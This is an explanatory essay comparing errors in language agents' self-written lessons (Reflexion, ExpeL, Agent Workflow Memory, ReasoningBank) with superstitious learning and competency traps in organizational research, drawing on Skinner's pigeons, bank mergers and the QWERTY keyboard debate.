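# Superstitious learning and competency traps as precedents for errors in the self-reflection of language agents

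## What do language agents write down after a task, and why compare them with organizations?

Superstitious learning and the competency trap are two ways that learning from experience can go wrong. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on organizations, defined both terms. Superstitious learning feels convincing, but the learner is wrong about how actions and outcomes are linked. A competency trap occurs when good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to keep using it, so that it never gains enough experience with a better procedure to make the better one worth using.

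Language agents now learn from experience too. A language agent is a large language model that repeatedly acts on an environment, such as a website or a code repository, and reads the result. Since 2023 researchers have built agents that write short notes about their successes and failures and consult them later. These notes are often based on a single attempt, and organizations tend to misread their history when they have few cases to learn from. Research on organizations may therefore help predict where agents will err. So far this is an argument by analogy. Experiments have to test whether agents make the same errors, and for the same reasons, and most of those experiments date from 2026.

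### From an episode to a lesson

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to outcome. A trajectory is the record of the actions and observations in an episode. A lesson is text that the agent writes about an episode to guide later ones. The agent saves its lessons, and sometimes whole trajectories, in a memory store.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows each step. It takes place in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a room with two desks. After searching the drawers, it found a mug beside a lamp on desk 1. It picked up the mug, reasoned that it now needed a lamp, and went to desk 2, which had none. There it gave the command to use the lamp twice, and both commands returned the message that nothing happened.

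The next step is the outcome, and ALFWorld signals only whether a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues needed some way to decide that an attempt had gone wrong. One was a rule of thumb that stopped the agent when it had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or had taken more than thirty actions. After the failure, the model received its own trajectory and wrote a lesson saying that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It added that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent would start there next time.

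The system stored this lesson, reset the room and put the lesson in the model's prompt for a second attempt. The agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues accept the lesson's account and attribute the failure to inefficient planning. The trajectory suggests a simpler explanation, that the agent had walked away from the lamp and was trying to use it from another desk. The order of the search probably did no harm, since the agent again took the mug first on its second attempt, which succeeded. The lesson helped because it included the lamp's location. Its diagnosis looks wrong, but the success would appear to confirm it.

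All the learning in this process is stored in the agent's memory, and the model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training, don't change. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) write the update as *M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*r*ₜ}, where *M*ₜ is the memory before attempt *t* ends and *r*ₜ is the lesson from that attempt. The agent then chooses its actions based on the task, its observations so far and the contents of *M*.

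### What four early designs store

Reflexion, from March 2023, stores a self-critique after a failure and nothing after a success. The agent uses its critiques only to retry the same task. The store usually holds one to three critiques, and all of them go into the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to select which ones to use.

Five months later, *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea across tasks. Its agent first collects successes and failures on a set of training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries. A model then reads either a failed and a successful trajectory of the same task, or a list of successes from different tasks, and maintains a list of general rules. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote for or against one. A new rule starts with a score of two. Each edit or vote in favour raises the score by one, each vote against lowers it by one, and the system deletes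 a rule whose score reaches zero. Rules are put to a vote because even a successful trajectory can be a poor example and lead to a misleading rule. On a new task, the agent receives the whole list of rules, along with the stored successes that most resemble the task. Zhao and colleagues worked only with deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so luck in the environment could not produce a false rule.

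*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, September 2024) stores procedures instead of critiques or rules. Each procedure, called a workflow, consists of a short description of a goal and the steps that reach it. Placeholders replace the details of the original case, so "dry cat food" becomes a placeholder for any product name. Workflows can build on one another. For example, an agent that had learned to find a place by its name on a map site later used those steps to begin a longer workflow for finding a postal code. When the agent learns as it works, without annotated examples, a language model judges each finished episode, and only the episodes it labels successful yield workflows.

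*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, September 2025) again draws lessons from failures as well as successes. Here too a model labels each episode a success or a failure without access to the correct answer. If the label is "success", the model is told to explain why the attempt worked and extract a strategy. If it is "failure", the model is told to reflect on the causes and work out how to prevent them. Either way it writes at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The system simply adds these to the store and retrieves items from the most similar past tasks when a new task arrives.

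The practice continues in current systems. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent for household devices that keeps only its three latest lessons. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) prompts a model to turn one concrete problem into a reusable "trap skill", to diagnose the root cause rather than just the last failed action, and to generalize only as far as the trajectory supports. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) gives a practical reason for keeping such procedures outside the model: tools and organizational conventions change faster than developers can retrain it.

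Researchers mostly test agents of this kind in a few standard environments, which differ in how much an agent can find out about its own mistakes. ALFWorld indicates little more than whether the task is complete. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, and it checks whether the agent achieved the required result. In HumanEval, the agent writes short Python functions, and unit tests, which compare a function's output with the expected value, can show which case went wrong. In tau2-bench, the agent handles service requests from a simulated customer under a written company policy, with access to the company's software.

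### Routines and the three problems of experience

Levitt and March start from three observations about organizations. Members mostly match a known procedure to the situation and seldom calculate the best choice. The procedures change gradually, in response to feedback about past results. And people judge results against a target, distinguishing success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. On this view, an organization learns when it encodes inferences from its history into routines.

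"Routines" here include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, as well as the beliefs that support them. They all guide behaviour and outlast the people who made them. A new employee can follow a safety rule without knowing about the accident that led to it. Levitt and March write that routines preserve "the lessons, but not the history". This makes experience easy to pass on, but people who inherit a rule often cannot check whether the original inference was sound.

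Agent designers have reproduced this separation, in one case on purpose. ExpeL's prompt for generating rules forbids mentioning the trials behind them, so that the rules stay generally applicable. ExpeL does store successful trajectories separately, so part of the history survives. Agent designers have also reproduced the sharp line between success and failure. ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory both give a whole episode a single success-or-failure label before extracting anything from it.

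Levitt and March describe three problems in the structure of experience that even careful organizations face. One is the paucity of experience, meaning that events supply too few observations for the complexity of what people want to learn, especially when conditions change quickly or the important dangers are rare. For an agent, the shortage can be extreme. A Reflexion lesson comes from one failed attempt, and ReasoningBank may derive three items from one trajectory. Suppose an agent fails to complete a purchase because the shop's server was slow. It has no second observation to help it tell whether the server or its method was at fault. An instruction to generalize only as far as the evidence allows, like the one in *EvolvingBrain*, encourages caution but does not supply the missing observation.

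Another problem is that experience becomes redundant. Ordinary learning makes routines stable, and stable routines end the experiments that learning needs. An organization that always does the same thing keeps collecting evidence about only that thing. In agents, the tendency to repeat comes from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues consider it an advantage that an agent facing a familiar task only has to imitate a stored success closely. If the system also stores the result, as Agent Workflow Memory does when it learns during use, each imitation can add another example of the same method without adding any examples of alternatives.

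Complexity of experience refers to the difficulty of separating causes. Many things happen at once in an organization while its competitors also learn and change, so the same routine can produce different results on different occasions. Similarly, an agent may take thirty actions in an episode and receive only one verdict at the end. Shinn and colleagues connect this to the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, where the task is to work out which action in a sequence deserves credit or blame. The model that writes the lesson may also lack basic facts about the environment. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found stored lessons that recommended calls to a website's programming interface, which the agent could not use because it could act only through a browser. The advice was sensible in general, but nobody had told the model that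 wrote it about that restriction.

Levitt and March saw value in learning from experience. They held that much of an organization's intelligence lies in its routines, and that one should compare learning with its real alternatives, such as bargaining and deliberate choice, which also produce mistakes.

### How far the two correspond

| In an organization | In a language agent | Where the match is loose |
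|---|---|---|
| Routine | Lesson | Managers and colleagues enforce a routine; a model can disregard a lesson in its prompt |
| Organizational memory: files, rule books, stories, shared habits | Memory store | Much organizational memory is unwritten; developers can read, copy or delete a memory store |
| Staff turnover | Fresh session, in which the model starts without any record of earlier episodes | Staff usually leave a few at a time; a fresh session removes everything outside the store at once |
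| Target that separates success from failure | Verdict from a test, a fixed rule or a model that acts as judge | Organizations revise their targets; those of a benchmark usually stay put |

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, tested the turnover row experimentally. Drawing partly on the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's account of routines, they built a team of coding agents that propose rules after repeated conflicts, for instance that a second agent must review any change to a shared interface. Fresh agents then worked on a different product, with no access to the earlier team's code or private memories. Their work reached 25.4% behavioural correctness without inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as readable text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. So lessons can help agents that never saw the history, and enforcement helps further. These rules had passed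 validation and approval, but a false rule that got through would reach the new agents in the same way.

Some differences matter more than those in the table. An agent can often repeat a task from the same starting point, as in the second attempt with the mug. One version of Ouyang and colleagues' system runs the same task several times and compares the trajectories before writing a lesson. A company cannot launch the same product five times into the same market. Paucity of experience is therefore partly a matter of choice for agents, at least in tests. In real use, some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

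The fixed weights matter mainly for the competency trap. The trap depends on people in an organization becoming more skilled at whatever they do most, and an agent with fixed weights does not improve through practice in this way. Its competence can still grow through what it adds to the store, as when one workflow becomes the first half of a longer one, but whether this is enough to produce a trap is an open question. Developers can also recover the original agent by emptying the store, whereas an organization cannot erase what its staff have learned.

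Finally, an agent has no career and belongs to no faction, so it avoids some sources of false lessons that Levitt and March identify in organizations. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own decisions and blame failures on others or on circumstances, and promoting people for good results produces executives who overrate their control over risk. But factions also restrain error, because people who opposed a decision are slow to call it a success, and a single model that acts, judges the result and writes the lesson has no such opponent.

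### Earlier uses of March's ideas for agents

Research on agents' faulty lessons has drawn on fields other than organizational learning. Dixit and colleagues, for example, borrow the term "confabulation" from psychology, where it means mistaking something your own mind produced for something you observed. But two papers from September 2026 make an explicit link to organizational learning by citing Levitt and March.

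Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated how teams of people and AI agents choose between ways of working, using formal decision rules instead of language models. In a stable environment, one rule earned 0.480 per task when it kept all past evidence and 0.452 when it did not accumulate any. After the worse way of working became the better one, the retained evidence delayed adaptation. This delay resembles a competency trap, but it occurs because old data outweigh new data, not because skill builds up in the inferior procedure.

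*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the idea to language models most explicitly, treating stored lessons as the routines of a simulated company. Language models play the company's managers, researchers and critics through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. After each period a judge, played by the same model, scores the company's decision and writes lessons into a "Playbook". From the second period on, every strategy memo must cite one of these lessons or argue against one. In three of the four runs, the lessons dealt largely with markets, buyers and technology, and the company adopted a new identity at all eight transitions between periods. In the other run, all fifteen lessons concerned procedures for testing ideas, and the company changed identity only three times.

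Ghosh concludes that the content of memory determined each firm's character, but the evidence is thin. The later runs were probably exposed to the records of the first, and the rise in scores over time may reflect the model's knowledge of real history rather than learning. The company with the procedural lessons was also the only one whose internal critic kept its own memory from period to period, and that critic imposed numerical conditions on every proposal. Four runs are too few to separate the effect of the lessons from that of the critic.

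## How do organizations come to believe false lessons?

The term "superstitious learning" recalls a pigeon experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Organizational researchers applied the idea to firms, where managers do the learning and the rewards are profits and promotions. Later experiments cast doubt on Skinner's explanation of the birds' behavior, but the argument about firms does not depend on that explanation.

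### Skinner's pigeons and their critics

Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds still developed a habit so distinct that two observers counting it could agree perfectly. One made two or three counter-clockwise turns between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

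Skinner put these habits down to accident. A bird happened to be making some movement when the food appeared, and the food made it more likely to repeat that movement. The next feeding came soon enough that the bird was often making it again when the food arrived, which strengthened the habit. After Skinner stopped the food, one bird that had come to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less gave up. It resumed when the food returned. Skinner then extinguished the habit a second time, and when he restarted the food, the bird began to walk around the cage instead and never hopped again. Skinner called such behavior "a sort of superstition" and compared it to the rituals card players use to try to change their luck.

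Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that the original report omits the number of sessions and how close in time each movement came to the food. The second omission is serious because Skinner's explanation depends on that timing.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons food regardless of behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Just after a feeding, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one activity that continued until the food came. Eventually, this activity was nearly always pecking at the wall around the food opening.

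Skinner's account does not easily explain how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. By Skinner's reasoning, the food should have strengthened that behaviour. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began pecking. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions. It had not pecked in any earlier session, so accidental pairing with food could not have started the habit. Staddon and Simmelhag thought the birds were mostly making a feeding movement in anticipation of food, but they did not think this explained every case.

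Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, used Skinner's schedule of five seconds of food every 15 seconds. Their four pigeons behaved almost identically within the first two sessions. They bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped against the wall that held the hopper, but none of them pecked it. If accidental rewards had produced the habits, the birds should have differed more. When the experimenters moved the hopper to the floor in the middle of a large chamber, the birds circled it, much as pigeons do when looking for food on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the habits came from the species' normal feeding behaviour, which rewards could modify only within limits. Skinner was not persuaded, and in chapter 11 of *Upon Further Reflection* he suggested that critics had challenged the effect possibly because it was such good evidence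 for the power of conditioning.

Unlike pigeons, members of a firm can state what they think caused a result, so a false belief can be observed more directly. But the dispute suggests a check that applies to any learner. If learners with different histories all arrive at the same "lesson", they probably had it before those experiences. Several agents that write the same advice after quite different episodes may be repeating something from their training.

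### From pigeons to firms

The organizational theorists James March and Johan Olsen described superstitious learning in organizations in *The Uncertainty of the Past* (1975). They treated learning as a cycle in which people act on their beliefs, their actions influence what the organization does, the outside world responds, and people revise their beliefs. In a review of organizational learning theory, Schulz (2001) summarizes four ways March and Olsen thought this cycle could break. Rigid job rules can keep people from acting on what they have learned. A staff unit may find a good solution that the rest of the organization never adopts. People may be unable to tell what happened or why, and fall back on myth or ideology. In the fourth, superstitious learning, the link between the organization's action and the outside world's response is broken, so the organization learns from a response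 it did not cause.

The later definition by Levitt and March, in which people misjudge the link between action and outcome, covers more cases. The action may have a real effect that people miss when they judge whether it succeeded. Suppose an advertising campaign raises a company's sales by 2% in a year when the whole market grows by 20%. If managers count any growth as success, they will call the year a success, but they would have done the same with no campaign or with one that drove away a few customers. Levitt and March describe several conditions under which judgments of success depend little, if at all, on the action taken.

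### Constant success and constant failure

Only an exceptionally bad routine fails when times are very good or targets are low, and no routine succeeds when times are very bad or targets are high. Moods can have the same effect, since euphoria after a decision can make every result look good and pessimism can make every result look bad.

In a simple model, a firm has two routines, A and B, such as two ways of launching a product. Each succeeds 90% of the time. The firm repeats a routine after a success and switches after a failure. If *p* is the success rate, the chance of a switch after any trial is 1 − *p*, so a run with one routine lasts 1/(1 − *p*) trials on average. For *p* = 0.9, that is ten trials, with nine successes and then the failure that ends the run. Nine successes with A are good evidence that A usually works, but they give the firm no information about B and so no reason to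 think A is better.

If 50 such firms start with A and 50 with B, about 35 of the 100 will succeed ten times in a row, since 0.9 to the tenth power is roughly 0.35. Around half of these will have used A and the rest B. Managers in both groups could cite ten successes in defence of their method, even though the groups differ only in their initial choice.

If both routines succeed only 10% of the time, the firm switches after nine trials in ten, and an average run with one routine lasts 1.1 trials. An occasional success looks like a discovery until the next failure. Levitt and March describe this frequent switching as a fruitless search for a routine that works. They argue that in both cases people feel strongly that they are learning, although they are learning little.

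The firm's rule does favor the better routine, but slowly. If B succeeds 95% of the time and A 90%, runs with B last 20 trials on average and runs with A last ten, so in the long run the firm uses B two-thirds of the time. But one run with each takes 30 trials on average, or 30 years for a firm that launches one product a year. In bad times, with success rates of 10% and 5%, the firm uses the better routine in only 51% of trials. A deliberate comparison would also be slow in good times, because the firm would need more than 400 trials of each routine to have an 80% chance of telling 95% from 90% at the usual 5% significance level.

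Real organizations probably do worse than this model in good times, because the model's firm drops a routine after one failure. Levitt and March expect success to strengthen the routines in use and inhibit others, so early, fairly arbitrary actions determine what the organization commits to. A firm that never retried a routine after one failure would have a different problem, the hot stove effect, in which it never corrects an undeserved bad first impression.

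Learning more slowly is only a partial remedy. Schulz describes 1981 simulations by Daniel Levinthal and March in which fast learners adapted to false signals as quickly as to correct ones. Slow learners were harder to mislead but took longer to respond to correct signals.

### Moving targets

The verdict also depends on the target, and organizations change their targets in response to results. The usual assumption, according to Levitt and March, is that a target follows some kind of moving average of past performance. A simple version is

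*T*ₜ₊₁ = *T*ₜ + α(*P*ₜ − *T*ₜ),

where *T*ₜ is the target in period *t*, *P*ₜ is the result, and α is the share of the gap between them that the organization closes each period.

When α is 1, the new target is the last result. Suppose one sales method brings in about 100 a month and another about 50, both with random ups and downs. A firm that sticks with either method will beat the previous month about half the time, so it will record the same mix of successes and failures with the good method as with the poor one. Only the first month after a change of method would reveal the difference.

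When α is small, the target adjusts slowly to changes in the market. Suppose a boom pushes the target to 100, and then the market shrinks until every available method yields about 70 a quarter. If the firm closes a tenth of the gap each quarter, the target will still be about 75 after 17 quarters. For more than four years, nearly every method will look like a failure, and managers who replace methods that seem to fail will replace all of them in turn. After a lasting improvement in the market, whatever the firm does will look like a success for years.

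Firms can also take their targets from each other. Suppose three shops earn 120, 100 and 80, their earnings differ only because of their locations, and each tries to beat the average of the three. The first always succeeds and the third always fails. If all of them adopt an improvement worth 10, the average also rises by 10 and their positions relative to it stay the same. The owner of the best-placed shop may conclude that its pricing or staff training explains its record, while the owner of the worst-placed shop may abandon practices that were working. Comparison with others removes the effect of a boom or slump that affects everyone, but it doesn't remove the effect of a lasting advantage that one firm has over the rest.

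### Who interprets the result

All of these errors could arise even if everyone in an organization interpreted results the same way, but people disagree about what a result means, and their interests influence their views. According to Levitt and March, leaders tend to take credit for successes and blame failures on others, while opposition groups tend to do the reverse. New leaders also judge past results more harshly than the leaders who produced them did. One disappointing year can therefore lead to two incompatible lessons, and the more powerful group may decide which one becomes a routine. The losing side often keeps its own version of events, which can gain influence if that side later comes to power.

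When a policy fails, its advocates are more likely than its opponents to conclude that the organization did not pursue it vigorously enough. If they also count every success in its favour, no result can count against it, and a failure becomes a reason to do more of the same. The advocates are sometimes right, because a good policy can fail through half-hearted execution. An organization can test this by specifying beforehand what full execution would look like and then checking whether it happened. An explanation offered only after the failure is much weaker evidence that execution was at fault.

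Ordinary habits of thought also contribute to false lessons. Levitt and March note that people pay too little attention to sample size, tend to treat events that occur close together as cause and effect, attribute too much to deliberate action, and assume that a big effect must have a big cause.

False lessons can also be pessimistic. Levitt and March mention that ordinary decision-making tends to produce disappointment afterwards. One reason is that a company choosing the most promising of ten projects will tend to pick one whose prospects it has overestimated. On average, the result will then fall short of the forecast, even when the choice was the best available. Managers may blame the decision or the people who carried it out, although the shortfall came from selecting the project with the best forecast.

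### Evidence from bank mergers

These arguments are plausible, but showing that a real organization has learned a false lesson is difficult, because the researcher has to know the correct one. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, tried to show this for American bank mergers. *Organization Science* published the study in 2009 as *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, with the same main findings.

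Zollo argues that experience builds both competence and confidence, which can grow at different rates. Competence here means understanding which decisions lead to which results, so an organization can carry out a task well without it. If confidence grows faster than competence, the organization falls into what Zollo calls a confidence trap. Zollo's example of the reverse is Intel, whose managers were not sure why their chip factories achieved such high yields, so they copied existing factories down to the colour of the walls and the size of the screws.

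Banc One, an American bank, had long experience of moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. When it acquired a Colorado bank that had already begun installing new systems, it tried to complete that change and its own conversion at the same time. A long period of instability followed. Zollo suggests that earlier successes had made Banc One overconfident, but one failure after many successes could also mean that this conversion was unusually hard.

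Bank mergers are a natural place to look for such traps because they involve many interdependent decisions, and once the buyer has absorbed the other bank, the buyer's accounts no longer show that bank's results separately. Zollo expected managers in this position to treat the number of mergers they had completed as a sign of their skill.

After interviewing 45 decision-makers at 12 banks, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest American bank holding companies in 1996. Of the 164 eligible companies, 51 replied. The analysis included only banks with at least five acquisitions, which left 29 banks and 167 acquisitions up to 1995. At each bank, the person who knew most about acquisitions, often the head of the mergers group, rated each of the bank's acquisitions from −2 ("many problems") to 2 ("great"). Perceived past success was the share of a bank's earlier acquisitions rated 1 or 2.

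Zollo measured actual performance by the buyer's share price over the 36 months after each acquisition. The measure is the sum of the monthly differences between the buyer's return and the average return of companies with a similar size and ratio of market value to book value. The average sum across acquisitions was −0.13, so buyers fell behind comparable companies by an average of 13 percentage points over three years.

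Managers' ratings of an acquisition were almost uncorrelated with this measure of its results (a correlation of 0.06). Perceived success in earlier acquisitions was associated with worse results in the next one. After controlling for factors such as the buyer's size and the quality of the bank it bought, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived past success was associated with a return 21 percentage points lower over three years. The number of earlier acquisitions had no clear effect by itself.

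Zollo then tested how the relationship changed with the number of earlier acquisitions, their variety, and how much of its knowledge the bank had written down. Zollo measured variety by differences in how profitable the acquired banks had been before purchase. Zollo measured written knowledge, or codification, by counting the tools the bank had developed for acquisitions, such as checklists for examining a target, manuals for converting computer systems, and staffing models. For a bank that was average on all three characteristics, perceived success one standard deviation higher went with a return 14 points lower. The table, calculated by summing Zollo's reported coefficients, shows how this figure changes when one characteristic changes and the other two stay at their averages.

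| Characteristic of the buying bank | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Number of earlier acquisitions | +4 points | −32 points |
| Written tools | −33 points | +5 points |
| Variety of earlier acquisitions | −28 points | 0 points |

So the negative relationship was strongest among banks that had made many acquisitions, had written little down, or had bought similar banks each time. It disappeared among banks with many written tools or varied experience. The +4 figure for banks with few acquisitions is the least reliable, because Zollo excluded deals by banks with fewer than four earlier acquisitions.

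Zollo argues that writing a manual forces managers to compare their experiences, admit errors and spell out what they think causes what. Varied cases help because they test a theory more severely and make managers less willing to generalize from the last deal. But the measures do not show that this happened, because most of the tools are checklists, manuals and planning models, and a bank can write a conversion manual without asking why an earlier merger succeeded. Good management may instead explain why some banks both produce more manuals and handle mergers better.

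The main result has other possible explanations too. Zollo mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more average ones. This alone would not make the relationship negative, because if past success had been pure luck, its correlation with the next result would be near zero. Investors' expectations are a more likely explanation. A return measures performance relative to those expectations, so a bank with a good reputation may already have a high share price with little room to rise. Comparing the bank with companies that have a similar ratio of market to book value only partly corrects for this. Banks may also buy the most suitable targets first, which would make later deals worse even if managers judged their own abilities correctly.

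The finding that managers' ratings bore no relation to returns is ambiguous for a similar reason. The managers may have been wrong about their mergers, or they may have known things about them that the share price didn't reflect, since it measures the value of the whole bank and buying a small competitor may hardly affect it. They also gave their ratings in 1996, when some of the deals were about ten years old, and many were rating work they had been responsible for.

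The 167 acquisitions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 29 banks, and when a bank made several acquisitions within three years, the same months of share prices counted towards more than one result. Zollo reports that adding separate controls for the most frequent buyers changed the results little. The study also did not measure confidence or competence directly. Zollo inferred a gap between them from a pattern in ratings and returns, but this correlation cannot establish that believing in past success made the next merger worse. To test that, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen banks falsely favourable reports on their mergers and see how they handled the next one. No bank would accept this, but a researcher can easily run the equivalent experiment on a language agent.

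## How do organizations get stuck with inferior routines?

In a competency trap, a firm can judge its results correctly and still settle on an inferior method. Its usual method may currently work better than the alternative only because the firm has practised it.

Levitt and March trace the problem to learning on two levels at once. An organization learns which routines to use, and it also gets better at the ones it uses. For example, an office chooses between software systems while its staff become more skilled with the one they already have. The results it compares therefore depend on the staff's skill with each system as well as on the systems themselves.

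Studies of aircraft production from the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell with practice, roughly according to *C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*⁻ᵃ, where *C*₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, *C*ₙ is that of the *n*th, and *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the labour cost by about a fifth, and the hundredth airframe takes less than a quarter of the labour of the first. A factory that compared its hundredth airframe of an old design with its first of a new one would probably prefer the old design, regardless of which was better.

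### A model of the competency trap

Suppose a firm has two ways of doing a job. Routine A performs at 50 and can reach 60 at most. Routine B performs at 30 but can reach 80. Each use of a routine closes a fifth of the gap to its ceiling, so after *n* uses

A = 60 − 10 × 0.8ⁿ and B = 80 − 50 × 0.8ⁿ.

The firm always picks the routine that currently performs better, so it starts with A. With use, A rises to 52, then 53.6, and gradually approaches 60, while B stays at 30. Five uses would raise B to 40, 48, 54.4, 59.5 and then 63.6, which is above A's ceiling of 60, but the firm never tries it. Each use of A also widens the gap between the routines, from 20 towards 30, so a later switch would cause a larger initial drop in performance.

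If B started at 49, this firm would never use it, however fast it learned. If B started at 51, the firm would use it from the beginning and eventually reach 80. The speed of learning matters only if something, such as a pilot project or a new manager, makes the firm try B. The table shows how many uses B then needs to pass A's ceiling of 60.

| B's starting performance | Each use closes 10% of the gap | 20% | 40% |
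|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 uses | 5 uses | 2 uses |
| 40 | 7 uses | 4 uses | 2 uses |
| 50 | 4 uses | 2 uses | 1 use |

If A has already reached its ceiling and the firm tries B twice before choosing, it will keep B in four of these nine cases and drop it in the other five.

Levitt and March claim that learning a new routine quickly lowers the risk of a trap, as the table illustrates, but that shifting quickly to whichever routine seems best raises it. The firm in the model is an extreme case of quick shifting, since it gives all its work to the routine that is currently ahead. A slower firm that alternated between the routines for ten uses would have A at 56.7 and B at 63.6, and would then choose B.

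They also expect an old routine to be displaced if a new one has much greater potential. In the model, this happens only if the firm tries the new routine or learns of its potential another way, such as by watching a competitor. If B's ceiling were 200 instead of 80, the firm would still never use it. But a single trial would be enough to make the firm switch, because it would raise B from 30 to 64.

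### The myopia of learning

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) treat the competency trap as part of a wider problem. They distinguish exploitation, which is using and refining what an organization already knows, from exploration, which is searching for new knowledge. March had simulated the tension between the two in 1991. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organization that learns from its results tends to do more of it. Levinthal and March describe three kinds of myopia that follow, in which learners overlook the long run, the larger picture and failures.

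Their example of overlooking the long run is Ford, which became very efficient at making the Model T but found changing to the Model A so difficult that it had to close its factory for a considerable time. Market power can have a similar effect. A firm that can impose its standards on others gets little practice in adapting to theirs, and it may have no time to learn once its power fades.

Overlooking the larger picture means that learning favors the learner's immediate surroundings over the wider system. Firms can copy another firm's useful discoveries, but the firm that explores bears the cost of its failed attempts. Each firm may therefore do best by waiting for others to explore, but if they all wait, there is nothing new to copy.

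People tend to overlook failures because they fail less often at something as they get better at it. They may then expect to succeed just as easily in fields where they have no experience. Rare events also distort confidence. Most nuclear safety engineers never experience a disaster, so they may overrate their ability to prevent one. Scientists may underrate their chances of making a major discovery because most of them never do.

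Organizations can also explore too much. Suppose the firm in the model has a target of 60 and gives every new routine three uses. It will drop B at 54.4 and start again with another routine at 30. Levinthal and March call this a failure trap. It occurs because most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly at first, and targets fall more slowly than they rise. The cycle can end if the firm finds an exceptionally good routine or lowers its target faster. Raising the target can help a firm escape a competency trap. With a target of 65, the firm would always be dissatisfied with A and would have a reason to try other routines. False reports that exploration succeeds could have the same effect.

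### Increasing returns and the keyboard

The competency trap is a case of increasing returns, in which doing more of something makes it more rewarding. The economist Brian Arthur argued that increasing returns could cause path dependence, where early, partly accidental events determine the outcome. Suppose a new user gets a benefit of 10 from technology A or 15 from technology B, plus 1 for every person already using the same technology. If a salesperson happens to sign up the first six users for A, the seventh gets 16 from A and 15 from B. That person and everyone afterwards choose A, although all of them would have been better off if the group had started with B. Without the extra benefit from other users, the seventh person would have chosen B regardless of the first six sign-ups.

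In this example the benefit comes from other users, whereas in a competency trap it comes from an organization's own practice. The standard QWERTY typewriter keyboard may involve both sources of benefit. Typists become skilled at one layout, and employers buy the machines that typists already know. Levitt and March name the keyboard as a familiar example of a competency trap. The economic historian Paul David had made it famous three years earlier in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which argued that competition had led the industry to standardize too early on the wrong system.

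The usual evidence that QWERTY is inferior comes from comparing it with a layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. In a US Navy experiment during the Second World War, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, describes the flaws in the Navy study. The Navy report compared the Dvorak group's first and last test scores, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with that of the last four. Averaging the first four scores was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. According to a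 later investigator, Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself.

These flaws make the Navy result useless as proof that Dvorak is superior, but the layouts may still differ. Three ergonomic studies that the critics cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Even if the advantage is real, it may not justify retraining. The Navy's Dvorak typists spent 83 hours on the new keyboard. At a 5% gain in speed, a typist would need 1,660 hours of typing, most of a working year, to recover that time.

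David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the critics assume markets end up close to the best outcome and leave it to others to prove otherwise. One sceptic had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists would not adopt a better keyboard if one existed. David considered this circular because it assumes that markets correct their own mistakes. The question still has some force, because a company that large could retrain its own staff and keep the benefit. Its failure to switch suggests that the benefit is small or that the company would have to keep paying to retrain new typists who had learned on QWERTY.

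David also separates path dependence from inefficiency. To establish path dependence, a historian has to show that several stable outcomes were possible and that the choice among them did not depend on the long-run consequences now at issue. Showing that the outcome was inefficient requires further evidence. The keyboard could therefore be path-dependent even if it is as good as any other.

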